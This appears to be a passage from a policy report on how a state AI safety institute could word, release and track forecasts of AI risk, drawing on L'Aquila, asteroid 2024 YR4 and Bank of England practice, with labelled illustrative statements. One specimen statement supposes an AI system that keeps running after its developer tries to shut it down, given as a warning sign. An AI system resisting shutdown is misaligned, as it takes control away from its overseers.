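After the L'Aquila earthquake, prosecutors charged six scientists and engineers, along with Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, with manslaughter. According to Eos, the charge was that the seven had failed to assess the risk adequately and had falsely reassured the public, contributing to 29 of the deaths. Many people nevertheless described the case as a trial of scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. Live Science's *L'Aquila Earthquake Scientists Win Manslaughter Appeal* reported that, according to prosecutors, De Bernardinis's reassurances had persuaded residents to sleep indoors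 on the night of the earthquake.

| Date | Court | The six experts | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | Trial court | Guilty, six years in prison each | Guilty, six years in prison |
| 10 November 2014 | Appeals court | Acquitted | Guilty, reduced to a suspended two-year sentence |
| 20 November 2015 | Supreme Court of Cassation | Acquittal upheld | Conviction upheld |

Physics World reported that the trial judge, Marco Billi, wrote that the defendants had uncritically taken part in a "media operation" ordered by the head of Civil Protection. The higher courts rejected this view of the six experts. INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court* describes their acquittal as final, and Cartlidge (2015) reported that the same ruling upheld the official's conviction.

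It's hard to know how many people would have survived without the reassurance. A lawyer for 11 of the roughly 30 plaintiffs said they could prove they had changed their habits because of it, according to The Independent's *Italian scientists win appeal against manslaughter charge*. The courts accepted that an official's reassurance can contribute to deaths when they upheld the conviction.

Residents might have been better off with a probability than with reassurance or alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake that week from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. An official could accurately have called both chances "very unlikely", even though the second is a hundred times the first. Knowing the numbers, a family in an old stone house might have chosen to sleep in the car for a few nights, while a family in a modern building might have stayed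 inside.

However, an order to evacuate at a risk of one in 1,000 would be a false alarm 999 times out of 1,000, and residents would soon ignore such orders, as Americans ignored orange alerts. Officials who try to avoid one of these mistakes therefore risk making the other. If officials publish the probability, people who understand it can at least decide for themselves, based on their own homes and fears.

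Reassurance about AI could do similar harm. If an institute called loss of control a "remote chance", a company might cut its monitoring staff, even if the institute meant 5 percent. Officials who fear prosecution or blame could also exaggerate every danger or say nothing.

### Who speaks when officials don't

An institute that stays silent avoids all these mistakes, but other people will still make claims about the risk. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They may well be right, but some of them sell the defences they recommended, and some build the models they are worried about.

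Companies also have reasons to reassure governments about risk. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described the two companies, both preparing to sell shares to the public, as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks. Campaigners have their own motives. The Australian charity that surveyed experts, for example, was also lobbying for an AI law.

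Disclosing only part of what is known can be worse than disclosing all of it or nothing. Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat during the week of cryptography warnings.

These anecdotes don't show that an official figure would have corrected anyone's beliefs. Companies and campaigners would still publish their own estimates, and they could quote the official one selectively. The official figure's value would depend on whether officials knew something the others didn't. That is much more likely for misuse, where intelligence agencies watch the attackers, than for extinction.

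## How should a state AI safety institute word and release its forecasts?

Space agencies and central banks have long published forecasts that can frighten people or move markets. AI risk is harder to measure than what they forecast, but an AI safety institute could copy some of their methods and avoid some of their mistakes.

### An asteroid with a 3 percent chance of impact

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Three teams, one American and two European, separately calculated the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 and posted their results online. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes what followed.

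| Date | Chance of impact | Official action |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | The teams checked one another's results and posted them |
| 27 January 2025 | 1% | NASA prepared formal warnings |
| 29 January | 1.3% | Astronomers notified the UN's space office |
| 18 February | 3.1% (2.8% and 2.3% from the European teams) | Observations continued |
| 20 February | Below 1% | Observations continued |
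| 24 February | 0.004% | Astronomers ended the alert |

The formal warnings came from the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the last figure.

The estimate could rise without anyone having made a mistake. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 Earths long, and that Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of impact is 1 percent. Better observations then rule out half the line. About half the time, Earth is in the part they rule out and the chance falls to zero; otherwise it doubles to 2 percent. Many harmless asteroids therefore look more dangerous before they look safe, as ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* explained to the public. 2024 YR4's chance of hitting the Moon later reached 4.3 percent, then fell to zero in March 2026, according to IAWN's *2024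 YR4*.

In slides for a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) also estimated that the figure would probably drop below 0.1 percent but could pass 20 percent in the worst case. If an estimate of 2 percent is sound, the chance that it ever reaches 20 percent is at most one in ten, because a fifth of the asteroids whose estimates reach 20 percent should hit. An AI institute could likewise say how far its next round of tests might move a forecast.

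Journalists kept asking why the odds of an asteroid impact had changed. The European Space Agency advised its partners to point out that a 1 percent chance of impact is also a 99 percent chance of a miss. NASA decided against publishing a map of places the asteroid might hit, but an amateur posted a fairly accurate one. A newspaper then redrew it, wrongly adding several countries, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

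Borzych called the episode "generally a public relations success", but he was working in the NASA office whose performance he reviewed, and he judged press coverage rather than surveying the public. An asteroid scientist writing in The Conversation thought that a probability alone had given people little guidance, and suggested waiting for more data or finding a better measure.

The astronomers also had hundreds of observations and well-tested physics, and they were tracking an asteroid that doesn't react to forecasts. An AI institute that published a 3 percent estimate of loss of control would have nothing comparable to base it on. The case shows that officials can publish a changing figure without causing panic, but it is weak evidence that an equally precise figure about AI would deserve the same trust.

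### Fan charts and scenarios at the Bank of England

For years, the Bank of England showed the uncertainty in its quarterly inflation forecasts with fan charts, in which bands around a central line widen further into the future. After some very large errors, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks had done about as badly. He recommended dropping the fan charts, which he thought had weak conceptual foundations and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank instead to describe the risks in words, publish its past errors and add scenarios, which are forecasts based on alternative assumptions.

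Bernanke wanted scenarios alongside the central forecast. In April 2026, with the Iran war making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast (Reuters, 2026). Two months later Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, defended publishing a central forecast in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that every scenario departs from some central case, so forecasters have one in mind even when they don't publish it. He added that dropping the fan chart does not remove the uncertainty it showed.

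Taylor also explained that Bank staff had set energy prices in the most extreme scenario at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets, so prices that high or higher had about a 5 percent chance. A reader who assumed the three scenarios were equally likely would have put the chance at 33 percent. Taylor suggested giving the public some guidance on the probabilities.

Investors may also dislike having to guess. Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that scenario-based guidance on interest rates might raise UK risk premia, the extra return investors demand for bearing uncertainty. His warning appears in *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell's collection of responses from people who follow the Bank.

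If an AI institute published scenarios of a brief escape, a long outage and a permanent loss of control without giving their probabilities, most newspapers would probably lead with the permanent loss of control. Readers could not tell whether the institute considered it a thousand times less likely than the brief escape.

### Six formats compared

Friedman and his colleagues make the best case for publishing a single number, because they found that good forecasters lose accuracy when they round their estimates to a band. Budescu would print a range narrower than the official band where the evidence allows, which lets readers see that the estimate is rough and where in the band it lies. Wintle and colleagues provide the best evidence for printing a probability word and its range together, which they found helped readers far more than a link to a table.

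In a brief for his research centre, CSET, Lohn favours two measures, belief and plausibility, which separate evidence for a disaster from the absence of evidence against one. Bernanke's best argument for scenarios is that they show how policymakers would respond if their main assumptions proved wrong. Mike McConnell, who oversaw American intelligence in 2007, wanted to keep the main judgements of intelligence estimates secret. Confidential estimates let analysts write for readers who know the background, and attackers learn nothing from them.

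| Format | Clarity | Honesty about ignorance | Resistance to misquotation | Diplomatic effects | Market effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | High | Poor without a confidence rating | Good, since editors can check it | Easy for rivals to compare or attack | Less guessing, but errors spread |
| Range | High if the authors explain the range | Fair | Fair, since writers can quote one end | Rivals may quote opposite ends | Investors may focus on the worse end |
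| Word with its range | High while the range stays attached | Fair | Fair, since writers can drop the range | Official scales differ between countries | Investors may react to the word alone |
| Belief and plausibility | Low for new readers | Best | Poor, since plausibility can be near 100% | Rivals can each quote the measure that suits them | Hard to turn into a price |
| Scenarios without probabilities | Clear story, unclear odds | Good on assumptions | Poor, since the worst one makes news | Easier for several states to sign | Investors supply their own odds |
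| Confidential estimate | High if readers can question the authors | Potentially very good | None after a leak | Allies can see it privately | None until a leak |

Most of the entries on diplomacy and markets are judgements, because nobody has tested these formats against one another on real governments or investors.

A range needs an explanation because "5 to 15 percent" may describe where most of the experts' answers fell, how far the institute thinks more research could move its estimate, or simply a standard band. The Bank's fan had a clearer meaning because it covered possible values of inflation, and anyone could later check how often inflation stayed inside it. That check isn't possible for a range around the probability of a single attack.

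Forecasts of AI-enabled cyberattacks are best given as a numerical range with the official probability term in brackets. The range gives the probability, and the term links the forecast to other government documents. For loss of control, an institute should report several panels' estimates along with the evidence on each side, and use scenarios only to explain how it might happen. It can use Lohn's questions about evidence without adopting his percentages. It should keep confidential any details that would help an attacker choose a target.

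### Caveats that a reader needs

Most caveats fail because they are too vague to use. The examples below are invented.

| Caveat | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Event and threshold | "A major AI incident" | One event that kills at least 50 people |
| Period | "By 2028" | By the end of 31 December 2028 |
| Policy | "On the current course" | No new law requires safety tests before release |
| AI progress | "If progress continues" | The length of tasks that AI can do doubles every six months |
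| Confidence and its basis | "Moderate confidence" | Moderate: good tests of models, poor data on attackers |
| Spread and dissent | "Experts broadly agree" | Half of the experts gave 2 to 12%; one agency gave 1% and explained why |
| Change since last time | "The risk is growing" | Up from 7% to 10% since June, mainly because of faster progress |
| What would change it again | "We will keep this under review" | We would halve it if independent testers confirmed a reliable safeguard |

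The sentence that gives the probability should also include the event, the threshold and the date, because journalists are most likely to copy that sentence whole. The American rule puts the level of confidence in a separate sentence, which is easier to leave out, so that sentence should come immediately afterwards.

UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), an official assessment of threats to UK public health, offers a partial template. Officials score likelihood and impact much as the National Risk Register does. They rate their confidence in each score separately and show it with arrows on a chart. No arrow means high confidence, and an arrow that crosses two boundaries means low confidence. A reader can see when officials are sure how bad a disease would be but unsure whether it will arrive.

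The health officials did not score "Disease X", a hypothetical new germ, because they thought their method was unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat. They expected such a disease to resemble one of the outbreaks they had already described. An AI institute has less reason to expect a permanent loss of control to resemble the incidents it has seen, which is another reason not to give that event an official score.

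The spread of expert opinion matters because an average can hide disagreement. Ten experts who all say 5 percent have the same average as five who say 0.1 percent and five who say 9.9 percent, even though the estimates in the second group differ about a hundredfold.

A change in the forecast also needs explaining. Suppose an institute puts the chance of rapid AI progress at 30 percent, and the chance of a disaster at 20 percent with rapid progress and 2 percent without it. The overall chance is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2, or 7.4 percent. Six months later, rapid progress looks twice as likely, which would raise the total to 12.8 percent. But new safeguards have cut the risk under rapid progress from 20 to 15 percent, so the institute publishes 9.8 percent. Readers who see only a rise of 2.4 points miss both pieces of news. (The size of each effect depends on which change the institute calculates first,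 so it should use the same order every time.)

The Bank of England did something similar in its first Forecast Evaluation Report, published in January 2026. Staff reran the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices that actually followed, and Taylor said that these and other global factors explained much of the largest error. This is a useful test of the model, but an institute could use it to blame every miss on its assumptions, so it should also publish how likely it thought those assumptions were.

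### Informing readers without steering them

*Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland and colleagues, 2020) advises experts to inform people rather than persuade them. It also recommends that they offer balance without false balance, disclose uncertainties, state the quality of the evidence, and warn readers about likely misunderstandings.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues tested the rules together in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022). In April 2021, they showed unvaccinated British adults either a persuasive text about COVID-19 vaccines, adapted from a health service website, or a version rewritten to follow the rules. On a seven-point scale, people rated the trustworthiness of the rewritten text at 5.39 and the persuasive text at 5.28, a difference small enough to be chance. People who doubted the vaccines clearly trusted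 the rewritten text more. An institute that wants sceptics to believe its warnings about AI therefore has a practical reason to include the evidence against those warnings.

A second experiment, on nuclear power, shows why ministers might still prefer persuasion. People trusted the persuasive text less, but it left them more supportive of nuclear power.

Stating that the evidence is weak can also discourage people from acting on it. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports experiments in which people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality trusted the information less, and were less willing to wear eye protection, than people who read that it was high quality. An institute that admits its evidence about loss of control is weak should expect some readers to do less about the risk. That is a reasonable response to weak evidence, and hiding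 the weakness would be a way of steering readers.

### Two specimen statements

The statements below apply these rules to AI. The one on cyberattacks gives an official probability.

> *Illustration only. No government has issued this statement.* We estimate a 55 to 75 percent chance ("likely") that by the end of 2028 attackers will have used AI to break into at least ten British operators of critical infrastructure through publicly known flaws, and a 25 to 45 percent chance that they will not. We will count a break-in if the National Cyber Security Centre confirms it and finds that AI located or exploited the flaw. Our confidence is moderate. The length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete has doubled at least every five months since late 2024, but we have poor data on how often attackers use AI. One partner agency puts the chance at 45 percent, because it expects operators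 to fix flaws faster. We assume that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and that no new law forces operators to replace old equipment. This is our first forecast of this event. We would raise it if freely available models matched today's best ones at hacking, and lower it if most operators replaced their oldest systems. We will update it on 3 June 2027. This is not a forecast of a national emergency. The National Risk Register separately gives a severe attack on water infrastructure a 5 to 25 percent chance within two years.

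The main range is the one the yardstick assigns to "likely", the word the NCSC used about AI attacks on old technology by 2028. The task lengths come from AISI's tests, and the last figure comes from the 2026 register. The threshold of ten operators, the exact dates, the confidence rating and the dissent are invented. The NCSC would have to make a new estimate for an event defined this precisely.

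The statement on loss of control gives no official probability.

> *This is an illustration, and no government has issued this statement.* We do not know how likely it is that people will lose control of AI systems with catastrophic results, and we give no probability of our own. Two panels have estimated related risks. In 2025, an Australian panel gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that loss of control would cause more than nine deaths or A$20 million in costs in Australia within five years. In June 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance by 2030 of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years at 0.08 percent if AI progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. The LEAP figures include misuse. The panels judged different events, so nobody should average their answers. The main evidence for concern is that no known method ensures that a model consistently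 acts as its developers intend. The evidence against it is that no AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that LEAP considered, although this is weak evidence about more capable systems. We have low confidence in all of these estimates, because there are no past cases to learn from. One leading company reports that AI's share of its research has risen from under 1 percent to 26 percent since February. We would be more worried if a system kept running for days after its developer tried to shut it down, and less worried if independent testers confirmed a control method that worked on new models. We assume no new safety laws, and will review this statement on 3 June 2027.

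The panel figures, the finding about control methods and the share of research are published. The confidence rating, the conditions for changing the assessment and the review date are invented. A minister may find the statement frustrating, but newspapers would have no official number to put in a headline.

### Who should publish?

AISI has the technical staff and early access to models, but it is part of the government, and its November letter came out alongside the prime minister's proposals. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Someone in both roles can get a warning to ministers quickly, but outsiders will find it harder to tell a forecast from an argument for a policy.

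AISI also depends on the companies it assesses, because it has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A company that disliked a forecast could withdraw its cooperation before the next one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the missing legal power among the gaps in Britain's approach, along with the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims.

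An independent body would have more freedom, and the Bank of England's rate-setting committee is a partial model. An Act of Parliament makes the committee responsible for interest rates, four of its nine members come from outside the Bank, and each member has to defend their own vote to Parliament. A Treasury representative attends its policy meetings but can't vote. Members of an AI forecasting committee could publish their individual estimates, so they wouldn't have to negotiate a single figure.

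The Bank's experience also shows why forecasters shouldn't make policy. Its committee both approves the inflation forecast and sets interest rates, and according to Taylor, it sometimes had to adjust the forecast substantially to send the right signal about rates. Aikman and Barwell (2026) note that people who follow the Bank have discussed making its staff responsible for the forecast. An AI committee with no power to restrict models would have less reason to distort its forecasts.

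An international panel would reduce suspicion of any one country, but negotiators tend to remove the most informative sentences. The asteroid teams avoided this by sharing data but calculating separately, without negotiating a common figure. Their published results differed by up to a third at the peak. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar AI institutes in ten countries besides Britain. If each institute answered the same precisely worded question, readers could compare the answers without waiting for a treaty. The answers would differ far more than the asteroid teams' did, because the institutes would lack a shared theory and see different secret evidence.

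The best arrangement for Britain would be for an independent committee to publish the forecasts, with AISI supplying test results and an international panel agreeing on the questions. The committee would need a legal right to see AISI's evidence, and AISI would need a legal right to test the models. Without both rights, the committee might know less than the ministry it was supposed to check.

### Dates, triggers and advance notice

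An AI safety institute should publish routine forecasts on fixed dates, as statistical agencies do with market-moving figures, so that publication itself alarms nobody. It also needs a rule for emergencies. The International Asteroid Warning Network must warn of any predicted impact with a chance above 1 percent if the object is more than 10 metres wide. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 met those criteria, no official had to decide whether a warning would look alarmist. An AI institute could similarly promise an unscheduled update whenever an estimate doubles or crosses a threshold announced in advance.

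A written procedure also helps when governments change. A new US administration took office on 20 January 2025, a week before the asteroid's odds of hitting Earth reached 1 percent, and its officials didn't know the notification rules. NASA's staff still told other American agencies on 28 January and the UN's space office on 29 January, and the UN told member states on 30 January. The figures were already on public websites, and the notices explained them to governments.

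ESA released some information before NASA did, and Borzych found that a few news outlets wrongly concluded that NASA wasn't engaged. Allied AI institutes should therefore agree on a release time. For a routine forecast, a day's notice would let allies prepare answers for their own press. They should all receive the final text at the same time, with no right to edit it, and the institute should keep a list of everyone who saw it. A country named as a likely target may need longer, as Zelensky's complaints about the invasion warnings suggest. If the forecast rests on an unfixed software flaw, the people fixing the flaw also need more time.

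NASA's planetary defence staff needed approval from their superiors to post summaries, although the underlying data were public. The American orbit team suggested approving a list of basic facts in advance, such as the current odds and the asteroid's size. Similarly, a minister could approve an AI institute's template once, and the institute could then fill in new figures without asking again.

### A public record of past forecasts

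Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to publish its forecast errors, explain them and say what it had done about them. An AI institute should keep every forecast online with its original wording, date and outcome.

Forecast errors are hard to judge without a benchmark. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large recent errors. An AI institute could compare its forecasts with those from a simple rule, such as assuming that next year's cyber losses will grow as fast as this year's. If the rule is more accurate, the institute should say so.

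The institute will also need many forecasts to check whether its probabilities are accurate. If it gives 20 independent events a 30 percent chance each, it should expect six to happen, but anything from two to ten would be unsurprising. With 200 such events, it should expect 60, and a total below 47 or above 73 would suggest that its probabilities were off. It could reach 200 in a few years by making dozens of small forecasts each year about test scores, fraud losses and software flaws. A good record on these would still be only weak evidence that it can forecast loss of control.

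A record can also show that forecasters are changing their minds too slowly. Bernanke criticised the Bank's habit of making each forecast by adjusting the previous one slightly, and Taylor described errors in the same direction from February 2025 to February 2026. If an institute raises its estimate of AI's hacking ability at every update, its first estimate should have been higher. To correct this, the institute could ask a second team to make each forecast from scratch, without seeing the previous figure.

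The institute should also include forecasts that nobody can score in the record, along with the reason they can't be scored. If the reason is often that the event was too vague, the institute needs to write more precise questions.
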